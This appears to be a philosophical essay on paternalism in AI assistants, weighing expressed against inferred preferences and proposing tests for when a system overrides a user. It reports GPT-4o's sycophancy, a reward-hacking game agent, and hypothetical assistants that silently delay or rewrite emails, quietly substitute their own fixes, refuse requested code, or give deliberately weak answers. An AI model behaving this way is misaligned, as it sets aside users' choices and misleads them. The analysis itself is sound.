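# Paternalism and legitimacy when AI developers decide which user preferences are authentic

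## Expressed wishes, inferred preferences and paternalism

Paternalism is interference with a person's choice, without that person's consent, for that person's own good. Philosophers have mostly debated it in cases involving governments and doctors, such as a law that makes motorcyclists wear helmets or a physician who keeps a grim diagnosis from a patient. The question now also arises for developers, the companies that train AI assistants. These systems act on an estimate of what the user wants, which can differ from what the user typed. The developer decides how the system forms that estimate and what happens when it differs from the user's request.

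Suppose a user has given an assistant access to their mailbox. At eleven at night they dictate a furious message to their manager and tell the assistant to send it. From earlier correspondence, the assistant predicts that the user will regret this by morning. The 2026 revision of OpenAI's Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave, mentions a regretted angry email; Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* quotes the passage. A mistake here would be hard to repair, and an earlier edition, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), gives sending an email as an example of an effect that is difficult or impossible to reverse.

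The system could send the message as written, which carries out the wish. It could ask whether the user really wants to send it tonight. That takes a few seconds and leaves the decision with the user, as long as the system accepts a "yes" and doesn't keep asking. It could hold the message until morning, which is close to asking if the user knows about the delay and can cancel it with one click. But if the user believes the message has gone, the system has overridden the instruction for the night. The system could also soften the text. This is only a suggestion if the user sees and approves the new draft. Sending it without approval sets the wish aside more thoroughly than delay does, because the manager reads words that the user did not choose and the user may never find out.

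The assistant could also refuse. Refusing because the user will be sorry sets the user's wish aside for the user's own sake, whereas refusing because the message threatens the manager protects someone else and raises different questions. Here, *override* means going against a user's expressed preference, or making it ineffective, on the ground that some inferred preference or interest of the same user should prevail. Silent delay, silent softening and refusal for the user's own good are all overrides.

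### Kinds of preference

An *expressed preference* is what a user says they want, in an instruction, a setting or an answer. In the example, it is "send this". A *revealed preference* is what an observer thinks a user wants, judging by the user's choices. If the user wrote three such messages earlier in the year and deleted each one the next day, the deletions might reveal a preference for keeping the peace. An *inferred preference* is what a system or its developer concludes that a user wants from any evidence, including the user's words, past choices and resemblance to other people.

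An *authentic preference* is one that counts as the person's own under some stated test. A preference can pass one test and fail another. A *distorted preference* is one that somebody says is not authentic, because of error, manipulation, compulsion or unjust circumstances. "Expressed" and "inferred" describe where the evidence for a preference came from, whereas calling a preference "authentic" is a judgment that someone has to make.

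Inferring preferences does not in itself reduce anyone's authority over their own affairs, and no assistant could function without doing it. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports an example from the revised Model Spec in which a user wants help comparing job offers. The model may use a priority that the user mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, as long as it makes the assumption visible and lets the user correct it. In this example the inferred preference fills a gap in the request, but in the email case it conflicts with the request, so the assistant cannot follow both.

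### From instructions to wellbeing

The philosopher Iason Gabriel gave the usual form to the question of how far an AI system should look past what people say. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) lists things that a system could be aligned to, meaning built to follow or serve. The list can also be read as a scale of how much discretion the system has, though Gabriel did not present it that way. A rough measure of that discretion is what the user could say to show that the system had got it wrong.

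| The system follows | What it does with the email | How the user can correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Sends it, word for word | By pointing to what they typed |
| Expressed intentions | Works out what the user meant, and does that | By saying "that is not what I meant" |
| Revealed preferences | Checks what the user did with earlier angry messages | With difficulty: their record counts against their word |
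| Informed preferences | Estimates what the user would want if rational and informed | Hardly: the system can put the protest down to poor information or reasoning |
| Wellbeing | Judges whether sending it would be good for the user | Not conclusively: their opinion is one piece of evidence |

There is a good reason for each move down the list. Literal obedience can go wrong, as it did for King Midas, who got his wish that everything he touched would turn to gold. Gabriel adds a real example, in which a program trained to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Serving intentions avoids this problem, but people can intend foolish things or base their intentions on false information. They also cannot supply new intentions fast enough to direct a system that works at superhuman speed. Behaviour is available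 when instructions are not, and economists have long experience of inferring preferences from it.

Yet behaviour is a poor guide too. People choose things that harm them because they lack information, are addicted or discount the future too steeply. Some also want less than they otherwise would because they have adapted to deprivation. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that a person may click on a link without the click benefitting them or reflecting their values, yet developers of existing systems still rely heavily on such evidence.

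Gabriel considers informed preferences, those a person would have with full information and sound reasoning, and suggests that they may come closer to authentic ones. But he notes that someone must apply a "corrective lens or filter" to the observed preferences, so the method is no longer strictly empirical. Even with this correction, a fully informed and consistent person could still want to harm themselves. A standard based on wellbeing addresses this problem because it depends on what is objectively good for the person.

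The last step may reduce discretion, since a developer working from a short public list of human goods has less room to invent than one who imagines what a better-informed user would want. People disagree less about whether health, shelter and friendship are good than about what a hypothetical version of a stranger would want, and Gabriel himself thinks the disagreement over wellbeing is relatively narrow. But the list does not settle whether self-respect outweighs job security for a particular user at eleven at night, and someone other than the user now makes that judgment.

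Gabriel's sixth and last target is values, meaning what the system morally ought to do, which includes the claims of other people as well as the user's own good. *Position* (2024), a paper on how people and AI systems should adapt to each other, still uses the first five targets, listing them in a table with Gabriel's objections to relying on revealed preferences. Commercial practice has moved beyond the first target, instructions. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the October 2026 revision requires models to understand what users intend and value rather than simply follow instructions literally.

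### Value learning and the problem of mistakes

*Value learning* means building AI systems that use evidence to estimate what people want, instead of having a programmer write it in by hand. The approach is appealing because nobody can write down everything they care about, and a system could instead work it out by watching people.

Inverse reinforcement learning is one family of methods for inferring a person's preferences from their behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes, and the system learns behaviour that scores well. In inverse reinforcement learning, the system observes what a person does, searches for a reward function under which those actions would make sense, and then acts to score well on that function for the person's benefit.

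Gabriel reports two difficulties with the method. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who gave it its early formulation in 2000, pointed out that many different reward functions fit any given behaviour. A function that scores every outcome at zero, for example, fits all behaviour, because no action could then be better than any other. The second, more serious difficulty is that the method in its simple form assumes people act optimally, when they do not.

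A person's behaviour can be written as *b* = *p*(*r*), where *r* is what they want and *p* is the way they turn wants into actions, including their haste, ignorance and bad temper. The observer sees only *b* and has to recover *r*, but different pairs of *p* and *r* can yield the same *b*. If the user has sent ten angry emails over the years and apologised for seven, they may value plain speaking and see apologies as a necessary part of working with other people, or they may value good relations and keep losing their temper. Both explanations fit this record, but the assistant should send tonight's message if the first is true and hold it back if the second is.

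More behavioural data will not settle whether a person wants something or does it by mistake. Asking the user helps, but the answer is also behaviour, and interpreting it requires an assumption about whether people answer such questions accurately when they are angry. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, whose 2018 work Gabriel cites, argued that what people want cannot be separated from their mistakes without assumptions about human rationality. The distinction therefore depends partly on assumptions from outside the evidence, and in a commercial assistant the developer chooses them.

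It can still be legitimate for a developer to infer what users want by modeling their mistakes. Nobody thinks a user who mistypes an address wants to write to a stranger, and an assistant can handle most everyday work with assumptions as modest as that one. Refusing to model mistakes isn't neutral either, because it assumes that users make none. That assumption is false, and it means treating every compulsive click as something the user wants.

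### When interference is paternalistic

Gerald Dworkin, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, gives three conditions. X acts paternalistically towards Y by doing or omitting Z when:

1. Z interferes with the liberty or autonomy of Y;
2. X does so without the consent of Y;
3. X does so only because X believes that Z will improve Y's welfare, or in some way promote Y's interests, values or good.

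In the email case, Y is the user and Z is, say, the silent delay. X is best understood as the company, because people there chose the rule for every user at once, probably months earlier.

Each condition has awkward cases, but Dworkin calls the first, that the act limits someone's liberty, the trickiest. He gives the example of a wife who hides her sleeping pills from a husband who may be suicidal. She acts without his consent and for his good, but it is unclear whether she limits his liberty. Only asking the user to confirm seems to fall outside the condition, much as a warning label on a cigarette packet does not, for Dworkin, interfere with the smoker. *Internal and External Paternalism* uses a broader condition that includes interference with a person's decision-making as well as limits on their liberty, which makes it easier to count a delay meant only to let a mood pass.

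The second condition is met when a person has not consented, even if they have not objected. The user whose email goes out in gentler words has done neither, because they do not know that the wording was changed.

The third condition is that the developer acts only for the user's good, but companies rarely have one motive. If a developer blocks furious emails because it fears lawsuits, its conduct is not paternalistic on a strict reading, though it restricts the user just as much. Dworkin wonders whether the "only" is too strong. A developer's stated reason therefore needs checking, since concern for the user sounds better than concern about liability.

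### Soft and hard paternalism

John Stuart Mill imagined a person about to step onto a damaged bridge. In Dworkin's retelling, the person speaks only Japanese, so nobody can shout a warning in time. *Soft paternalism* permits interference only with choices that are not voluntary enough. It allows a bystander to hold the man back to find out whether he knows the bridge is damaged, but the bystander must let him go if he knows and still wants to cross. *Hard paternalism* also permits interference with voluntary choices, so the bystander may sometimes keep hold of him even then.

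The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg gave the soft view its best-known modern statement. As Dworkin summarizes it, when people are not acting fully voluntarily, others may step in to supply information or point out a defect in their reasoning, but must respect any voluntary choice they then make. Richard Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, sets the threshold for intervention at choices that were not made "in a substantially voluntary way".

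Mill's case is persuasive because the missing fact is plain, the stop is short, and the man's own answer settles the matter. The same is true of some emails. If a user thinks they are writing to one manager but has addressed the whole department, an assistant that stops and tells them does what the bystander did. A prediction that the user will regret an email is less simple. The user may want a change to the rota and wrongly believe that an angry email will achieve it, which is a mistake about means. Or they may want to have said it, whatever follows. They could regret the email in the morning in either case, but in the second the system would be correcting an end that the user holds. Dworkin uses a separate pair of terms for this distinction. *Weak* paternalism interferes only with mistaken means, while *strong* paternalism also interferes with mistaken ends.

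A developer who calls the wish to send the email inauthentic is reclassifying a choice as insufficiently voluntary because of a theory about which of the user's moods reflects what they really want, without having found any fact that the user was missing. The developer reasons that the user would not want to send the email when calm, so the wish belongs to the anger rather than to the user, and blocking it thwarts nothing the user really wants. This reasoning makes the override resemble the bystander's hand on the man's arm. The override may not even look like interference without consent, because the "real" user supposedly agrees, but Isaiah Berlin warned about rulers who speak for people's real selves.

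The worry has a precedent in the philosophy of paternalism. Thaddeus Pope argues that Feinberg stretched the definition of soft paternalism until it justified interferences that were really hard paternalism. If Pope is right, a careful writer did this with no product to defend, and a developer who has one could do it too.

Still, the claim that an intervention is soft paternalism is sometimes true, because people do act in states that they would disown. Dworkin sketches an argument that all of us, knowing that we are subject to depression, would agree in advance to short-term interventions against suicide. One test is how the system responds when the user, told of the prediction, replies that they have thought about it and want the email sent. Feinberg's principle requires the system to send it, unless there is some independent sign that this second choice is not voluntary either. If the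 developer's only ground for discounting the reply is that it repeats the wish already judged inauthentic, then no answer from the user could count, and the paternalism is hard even if the developer calls it soft.

### Being right and being entitled

Suppose the system holds the email overnight and the user is relieved in the morning. The prediction was correct, but that does not show that the company had the right to act on it. A stranger who reads someone's letters may accurately predict what they will regret, yet nobody thinks this entitles the stranger to intercept the post.

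*Legitimacy* is the right to make a decision for others, which is separate from whether the decision is correct. Gabriel relies on the same distinction when he discusses moral principles for AI. Even a developer who had found the true moral theory could not expect to persuade everyone of it, and building it into powerful systems anyway would impose one group's values on everyone else and could lead to domination. Gabriel is writing about principles for whole societies, so his argument does not automatically apply to a single user's mailbox, where the values in question are supposed to be the user's own. But the question of who may decide still applies. OpenAI raises a similar question in *Our approach to the Model Spec*, where it explains that training models to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's own view of society's good would leave the company "adjudicating morality at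 a very broad level".

Whether a developer judges a user correctly depends on evidence about that user, such as their history, their state of mind and what they say later. The developer's right to make the judgement depends on other things, including what the user agreed to and whether anyone can hold the developer to account. A developer can therefore be entitled to make a judgement that turns out to be wrong, or make a correct one without being entitled to. Suppose a user told the assistant a month ago to hold anything they wrote in anger after ten at night. The assistant holds one such message, and in the morning the user wishes it had been sent, because they had found exactly the right words. The assistant misjudged the user but had permission to hold the message.

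## Deciding whether expressed wishes can simply be followed

A developer could avoid judging which wishes are authentic by building an assistant that does what users ask. The main objection is that this policy can fail people by their own standards, even when the company wants only to please them. The objection is easiest to see in social media feeds, where companies infer what users want from their clicks. Applying it to AI assistants takes further argument, because users tell an assistant what they want in words.

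### Two selves and one stream of clicks

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) begins with a party host wondering whether to refill a bowl of potato chips after a guest has eaten nearly all of them. The guest may love chips, or may be unable to stop eating them and hope the host will move the bowl. In the second case, a host who takes the eating as proof that the guest wants more chips will make matters worse.

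Their model divides a user into two selves. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item on the screen, while system 2 looks ahead. If an item appeals to system 1, the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to leave. If it doesn't, system 2 decides. System 2 also decides whether to visit the platform at all, and it makes that decision knowing how system 1 will behave. The model has four quantities:

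- *v* is the average value of an item to system 2 while system 2 is still interested.
- *W* is what the user could get from spending the same time elsewhere.
- *q* is the chance, after each item, that system 2 still wants more.
- *p* is the chance that an item hooks system 1, a property that the authors call "moreishness".

A visit has two stages. System 2 gets something out of the first, which lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average and brings a net gain of *v* − *W* per item. Then system 2 has had enough, but the user stays for as long as each item hooks system 1. That adds *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, and each costs the user *W*. Putting the stages together gives:

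Expected net benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

Expected items viewed = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

If the net benefit would be negative, the user stays away and both figures are zero. Suppose *v* is 2, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.8, and the platform can vary only how moreish its content is.

| Moreishness (*p*) | Expected items viewed | Expected net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
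| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

The platform can observe how many items people view but not how much they benefit. As it raises *p*, visits get longer and the change looks like a success, until *p* passes 5/6 and the user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only moreishness varies, the setting that maximises engagement leaves the user with no net benefit. But long visits can also be good for the user. With *p* at zero and *q* at 0.9, the user again views ten items on average, and the net benefit is ten. The platform cannot tell these two users apart by session length alone.

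The problem arises even when the platform is assumed to want only to make its users better off. A third party who wrote a browser plug-in to reorder the feed for the user's benefit would make the same mistake if clicks were the only evidence.

Removing everything tempting would also be a mistake. Suppose that items become more enjoyable to system 2 as they become more moreish, so that *v* equals 2 + *p*. The user's net benefit then peaks at about 6.5, when *p* is about 0.55, compared with 5 when nothing is moreish. A platform that maximises engagement would push *p* to about 0.9, where the benefit is again zero.

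This result is theoretical, and even within the model the user on average never ends up worse off than if they had stayed away, because system 2 foresees the wasted time and would refuse a visit that wasn't worth it. The model therefore shows how a platform can cancel out the benefit it provides, but not how it could do net harm. The model also explicitly assumes that system 2's preferences are the person's "actual" ones, and the table depends on that assumption. Someone who thought impulsive enjoyment counted too would still see value in the last five items of a ten-item visit.

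Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several ways for a platform to learn more. It could check whether fewer people visit as sessions get longer, or insert breaks and see whether users leave when one comes. If autoplay increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish. They acknowledge that such conclusions rest partly on the designer's intuition about what each feature does.

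They also suggest asking users how much time they want to spend. In the example, a user who views ten items would say they wanted five. This remedy matters for assistants because it uses an expressed preference to correct what the platform inferred from behaviour. The model therefore gives a reason not to rely on clicks, but no reason to distrust what people say after some thought. A typed instruction might be a considered request or, like a click, an impulse. Someone who tells an assistant to book a dentist has probably thought about it, while a furious email to a manager may be an impulse even though it is written in full sentences.

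### Approval as a guide

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, because the model had become sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, and that the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of the model's replies. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data.

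The model began to flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger, urge them to act impulsively and reinforce negative emotions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, the company had concluded from usage data and user feedback that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version.

GPT‑4o could have become sycophantic without any user asking for flattery, since users rated replies one at a time and each thumbs-up could have been a sincere response to a pleasant answer. OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user ratings probably made this worse because they sometimes favour agreeable replies. Its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the failure to too much weight on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's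 interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Approval can mislead in other settings too, since users also give higher ratings to conversations that researchers have flagged as disempowering.

The episode was not a controlled experiment. OpenAI changed several things at once, called its explanation an early assessment and gave no figure for how much the thumbs data had contributed. Still, it shows a company following users' approval and getting a result it had not intended. A small group of users who tried the model before release seemed to like it, while some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

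OpenAI proposed two remedies that differ in how much they leave to users. The first was to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which requires the company to estimate what users will later be glad of. The second was to give users more control, for instance through a choice of default personalities, so that the company would have to guess less about what they want. The correction also relied partly on what people said, since complaints were part of the evidence that the update had gone wrong.

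### The argument that neutrality is impossible

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein (2003) argue in *Libertarian Paternalism* that it is often impossible for developers to keep their own views out of a product, though a defender of deference might still want them to. They imagine the director of a company cafeteria who discovers that the order of the food affects what people take. She could choose the order she thinks is best for her customers, choose at random, or choose the order that would make them as obese as possible. Thaler and Sunstein doubt that anyone would recommend either of the last two.

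Thaler and Sunstein give the example of American workplace savings plans. In most of these plans, employees who do nothing are not enrolled. Some employers reversed this, enrolling people automatically and letting them opt out. Citing work by Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea, Thaler and Sunstein report that initial enrolment rose from 49 to 86 per cent. The employer has to choose some rule for people who do nothing, and either rule affects what they end up with. The employer could instead require everyone to make an explicit choice, but that requirement is also imposed, and some employees would rather not have to choose.

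Thaler and Sunstein's libertarian paternalism permits institutions to steer people towards what is good for them, provided that people remain free to choose otherwise. A planner cannot always identify the right arrangement from people's choices, because those choices may depend on the arrangement already in place. One alternative they propose is to pick the rule that the fewest people opt out of. But few opt-outs are weak evidence that a rule is good, because inertia, one of their own explanations for why defaults stick, would keep people in a bad plan as well as a good one.

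Developers are in much the same position as the cafeteria director, because an assistant has to answer at some length, in some tone and with some readiness to disagree. When OpenAI explained the GPT-4o update, it noted that a single default could not suit all 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week, but it still had to ship one.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, describe preferences as layered, changeable and partly constructed through interaction. A person has immediate wants, practical goals, commitments tied to their identity, and broader values, and these can conflict. Acting on a preference can change it, as people often value an option more after choosing it in a difficult decision. People can also express different preferences depending on whether they are asked to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them.

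If this is right, a system that defers to what a user wants today may be deferring partly to the effects of its own earlier conversations. Suppose an assistant has spent six months agreeing with someone, and that person now finds disagreement unpleasant and asks for less of it. If the assistant complies, it is following a preference it helped produce. The plan to measure long-term satisfaction has the same problem, because a system can raise satisfaction by changing what satisfies people.

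Kanwal and Tran rely mostly on research into human choice, tools and older media, so how far today's assistants reshape preferences remains an empirical question. Their argument also makes it harder for a developer to justify overriding users. If interaction helps to construct preferences, there may be no finished set of real wishes for the developer to discover, and trying to find them would be one more influence on what the user wants. They want preferences to develop in ways that are coherent, reflectively endorsed and protected from manipulation, but somebody still has to judge whether a change in a particular user meets that description.

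### Influence with an aim

Critics of nudging, as libertarian paternalism was later called, accept that every way of arranging choices influences people but deny that this justifies influencing them on purpose. *In Defense of Intentionally Shaping People's Choices* (Pedersen, 2022) defends the practice, but first sets out the objection that intentional shaping is avoidable and replaces the chooser's judgment with the planner's. Ivanković and Moles (2025) list related objections, including that nudges manipulate people and weaken their control over their own deliberation. They also record Thaler and Sunstein's reply that many such objections are "a literal nonstarter", because some influence is inevitable.

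That reply depends on using "paternalism" in two senses. Thaler and Sunstein define a policy as paternalistic when it is chosen with the goal of making people better off by influencing their choices. But when they conclude that paternalism is often unavoidable, they describe it as "effects on individual choices". Such effects may be unavoidable even when nobody has that goal. The cafeteria director could arrange the food to keep the queue moving, knowing that this will sell more cake, without trying to change anyone's diet. Gerald Dworkin's definition is even harder to meet, because it also requires interference with liberty or autonomy, and it is doubtful that putting fruit before cake interferes with either.

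The critics have not shown that aimed influence is always worse. A director who knows that arranging the food one way leads to healthier lunches needs some reason to ignore that. Yet aiming does make a difference, particularly in software, because an AI system with a target for a particular user can keep adjusting its approach until that user's behaviour changes, whereas a director who wants people to eat apples moves the fruit once, for everyone. Collins's *Do nudges diminish autonomy?* quotes the philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch, who call shaping people's choices for their own benefit "alarmingly intrusive" to the extent that it lessens their control over their own evaluations.

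Sunstein has since applied his approach to AI. He proposes "Choice Engines", which would steer each person towards what they would choose if they had adequate information and no behavioural biases, while leaving every option open. Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* objects that the engine's standard would determine what counts as a bias and what counts as a preference. Someone who keeps accepting its recommendations may gradually come to want what it recommends, and would experience this as self-improvement. This argument uses Kanwal and Tran's premise against the people who would do the steering. The evidence that preferences would shift in this way is weaker than the prose suggests. Cosmos Institute cites a study in which students using ChatGPT scored 48 per cent higher on practice assignments and 17 per cent lower on later exams without it, but the study's finding is about skill and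 does not show that anyone's preferences changed.

The user's later approval cannot always settle whether the steering was right. Collins's *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences* reproduces an exchange in which Sunstein discusses two people who would think themselves better off whichever way they had been nudged. Sunstein accepts that the choice between the nudges cannot be based on their own judgment and has to rest on some assessment of their welfare.

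### Widening opportunity instead

The economist Robert Sugden rejects the assumption that the reflective self should take priority. In *Paternalism and entrepreneurship*, he describes planning on a Friday to spend the next day tidying his garden. Saturday is sunny, and he goes to the seaside instead. A café owner there has read the weather forecast, expected people to come on impulse and bought extra crab for sandwiches. She has catered to a wish that he did not have on Friday and that went against his plan, and he is glad she did.

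Behavioural economists sometimes call the two selves the Planner and the Doer. Sugden asks why anyone else should take the Planner's side. When quick thinking produces a false belief, as in an optical illusion, we can correct it against a fact. There is usually no such fact about how much a cinnamon bun is worth to someone, so there is no reason to suppose that reflection reveals its true value. He and two co-authors have also criticised the wider project of "purifying" preferences of error.

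In *The opportunity criterion*, Sugden (2004) proposes a standard that does not require people to have coherent preferences. He later writes in *Opportunity and Preference Learning* that people should have the opportunity, whenever they face a choice, to satisfy whatever preferences they then want to act on. He pictures a person who regards their future preferences as their own, including those they cannot predict or would not now approve of, so nobody has to decide which are authentic.

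Sugden illustrates the idea with an economy in which consumers divide their resources between wine and money, which stands for everything else, over two periods. In the first period, a consumer gives wine a quarter of the weight and money three quarters, and expects to keep doing so, but in the second period the weights are reversed. If no one anticipates this, the price of wine rises from 1/3 to 3, and the consumer drinks half a unit in each period. If traders anticipate it, they buy wine in the first period and sell it in the second. The price then stays at 1, and the consumer drinks a quarter of a unit in the first period and three quarters in the second.

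Sugden thinks the traders have done the consumer a service, because at each point he could get what he then wanted and was willing to pay for. But judged by the consumer's first-period preferences, the traders made the outcome worse. Under Sugden's own formula for those preferences, the outcome scores about −0.84 with traders and about −0.69 without them, so the Planner would prefer the outcome without them. Sugden reaches his conclusion by refusing to give the Planner priority, and Kleinberg and colleagues reach theirs by granting it, but neither model can show which self ought to have priority.

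Sugden offers his criterion as a guide for public policy, but it also applies naturally to assistants. A developer could let users choose how blunt the system is, or offer a delay on late-night emails that they can switch on and off. The breaks that Kleinberg and colleagues discuss would also fit the criterion if users chose them. The developer could offer all of these options without a theory of what users really want.

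A standard concerned with which options people have does not remove the need for a default. Both of the savings schemes that Thaler and Sunstein compare let employees join or stay out, yet initial enrolment differed by 37 percentage points. Such a standard is little help in choosing between schemes that offer the same options.

Sugden accepts that some people would choose to have their options limited by outside constraints, to protect themselves from impulses to consume harmful and addictive products. Markets serve these people poorly, because a firm that sells a constraint can expect a competitor to sell a way around it. He concedes that his criterion may need amending for such cases, though he regards them as exceptional. They may be more common among people who use a product compulsively, and a developer who offered those people only more settings would leave them with the problem they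 wanted help with.

A developer has good reason to examine users' wishes before acting on them, especially when the evidence is a click or a quick rating, but that doesn't mean the developer should be the one to do it. The party host can ask the guest about the chips, and a user can review their own habits with the help of a record or a friend. Thaler and Sunstein address their advice to anyone who must design plans for others, "from human-resource directors to bureaucrats to kings", but this advice is for people who already hold that position and doesn't explain why an AI developer should hold it.

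## Recognising an override and reading the developers' own rules

A user who gets a refusal, a delay or an altered reply cannot tell from that alone whether the system has overridden them. It may instead have misread the request or be protecting someone else, and each case calls for a different complaint. Four questions help tell these cases apart.

1. Did the user express a preference on this point? If not, the system is interpreting the request or filling a gap in it.
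2. Did the system go against that preference, or make it ineffective? If the user can hear the objection, answer it and still get what they asked for, the system has only given advice.
3. Would the developer have imposed the restriction if nobody else, no law and no company interest had been at stake? If so, the user's supposed good was reason enough, and this is an override.
4. Would the developer have imposed it on a user who stood to lose nothing by having their way? If so, some other reason was enough, and that reason needs a defence of its own.

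A developer that answers yes to both of the last two questions, for instance because it worries both about harm to its users and about being sued by them, must defend the restriction on both grounds. If it answers no to both, neither reason was enough alone. The restriction then depended partly on concern for the user, so it is still partly an override. Outsiders seldom know a company's reasons, but they can look at where a restriction applies. If it also applies to users it cannot help, it probably has a purpose other than helping users.

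An assistant can serve someone badly without overriding them. OpenAI's February 2025 Model Spec gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and loses all their files because the assistant misunderstood the task. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, gives the milder example of a user who asks for help with the flow of an essay and probably doesn't want the content rewritten. It would be an override if the user had added "leave my argument alone" and the assistant had changed the argument anyway to spare them embarrassment.

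The second question needs care because asking also burdens the user. A person who knows their request is ambiguous may prefer a quick best guess to a round of questions. Asking becomes an override when the system will keep asking whatever the user answers. A system can also defeat a request while appearing to comply, by deliberately giving a weak answer and not telling the user.

### Five cases

Mowshowitz reproduces an example from the October 2026 Model Spec in which a user tells an assistant to order chicken pad Thai from somewhere nearby for under $20. The assistant finds an old email in which the user warned a different restaurant about a severe peanut allergy. OpenAI wants the model to mention the allergy and ask whether to add a note to the order. It counts adding the note silently as a mistake on privacy grounds, because the user had told the restaurant about the allergy, not the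 model. The user had said nothing to the model about peanuts, so on the first question the silent note looks like gap-filling. But Mowshowitz points out that pad Thai normally comes with crushed peanuts. Someone who orders it has arguably asked for them, which would bring the silent note closer to an override.

In the second case, a programmer asks the assistant to fix a bug in a way that the assistant thinks is wrong. Anthropic wants Claude to advise the user by voicing its concerns, and then to attempt the fix they asked for. If the assistant quietly used its own method because it thought the user would be better off, it would be overriding them, even if the code ran perfectly.

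In the third case, a traveller tells the assistant to get a $150 ticket-change fee cancelled by any means. Customer service says that the airline waives the fee only for bereaved passengers. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* reports that OpenAI forbids the model to invent a death in the family and requires it to admit that it failed and ask whether the traveller will pay. The model goes against "by any means" to protect the airline from a lie, not because of any view about what is good for the traveller.

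Suppose a user asks for finished code and says they don't want a lesson, but the assistant gives hints instead of the answer, on the grounds that people learn more by working things out. This is an override because the system goes against a preference the user expressed, solely for the user's own improvement. It is still an override if the user does learn more.

The last case resembles the fourth. Anthropic imagines training a model always to recommend professional help when someone raises an emotional topic, even in unusual cases where this isn't in the person's interest. It worries that the model would come to care more about "covering myself" than about the person. Suppose a developer adopted such a rule, and a user who already had a therapist only wanted to talk through a row with their sister. The assistant recommends a therapist anyway and won't discuss the row, explaining that it is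 thinking of the user's wellbeing. If the developer would scrap the rule were there no risk of a lawsuit, the appeal to wellbeing is a cover for concern about liability. The same test applies to cost. A company that shortens its answers and tells students that short answers make them think should be able to say whether it would still shorten them if long answers were free.

Strictly speaking, this fifth case isn't an override, but the false reason does its own harm. A user who is told that a rule protects their wellbeing may respond by describing their situation. That won't change a rule that exists to protect the company, so the user will waste their time.

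### Paternalism as a change in someone's options

These questions start from what the user said. The capability approach, which Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum developed, instead judges how people's lives are going by what they can actually do and be. Researchers have built a formal model of AI assistance on this approach, in which unjustified paternalism means changing the options open to a person without meeting the burden of justifying the change.

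The definition gives much the same results as the four questions when applied to the angry email. A warning leaves every option in place, while silently delaying or softening the email removes one. Whoever changed the options then has to justify the change, so the user doesn't have to prove that they had thought the matter through.

The two approaches give different answers when users have not yet asked for anything. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT two weeks later, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. People who liked GPT-4o lost an option, but a test that requires an expressed preference would miss those who had never said they liked it. Whether such a removal is paternalistic depends on the reason for it. Withdrawing a model because it costs too much to run is a business decision, but withdrawing it because users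 have grown too fond of it would need the justification that the definition requires.

A definition based on options has a gap too, because steady persuasion can change what a person does while leaving every option open. The result also depends on which options are counted. A developer could argue that it removed nothing from the user who got hints instead of code, since that user can still write the code unaided or go to a competitor. The argument is weak if the user's files and history are all in one product.

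### Where developers make the decision

Developers usually decide in several places how a system will treat a wish, long before anyone types it. A *classifier* is a program that sorts messages into categories, such as "possible emotional distress". *Routing* means choosing which model receives a message based on its category, as OpenAI did with some emotional conversations in 2025. An *operator* is a business that builds its own product on a developer's model.

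| Where the decision is made | What it settles | What a user can see |
|---|---|---|
| Training feedback | Which kinds of reply the model learns to produce | The resulting behaviour, but not the ratings or their weight |
| Written behaviour rules | What the developer is aiming for | The published text |
| Operators' instructions | What a particular app will and won't do | Often nothing |
| Classifiers and routing | Which messages get special treatment, and from which model | Whatever the product chooses to display |
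| Product defaults | Tone, warmth and the choice of models | The settings menu and any announcement |

The written rules are the easiest item in the table for users to read, but they don't control all the others. When OpenAI's April 2025 update made GPT-4o flatter people, the company's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, so anyone who read it that week would have had the wrong idea of how the product behaved. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether models follow their developers' published rules, cites the episode as an example of a model behaving differently from what its developer had promised.

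The rules may also have shaped training before the public saw them. Interconnects' *OpenAI's Model (behavior) Spec, RLHF transparency, personalization questions* discusses the first Model Spec, from May 2024, and infers that OpenAI's training team already had a similar document. The team would probably have used it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's judgements of sample replies shape the model. This is an outsider's guess, but a plausible one. Someone has to tell the people judging the replies whether to prefer a blunt refusal or a gentle warning, and that instruction then affects every user.

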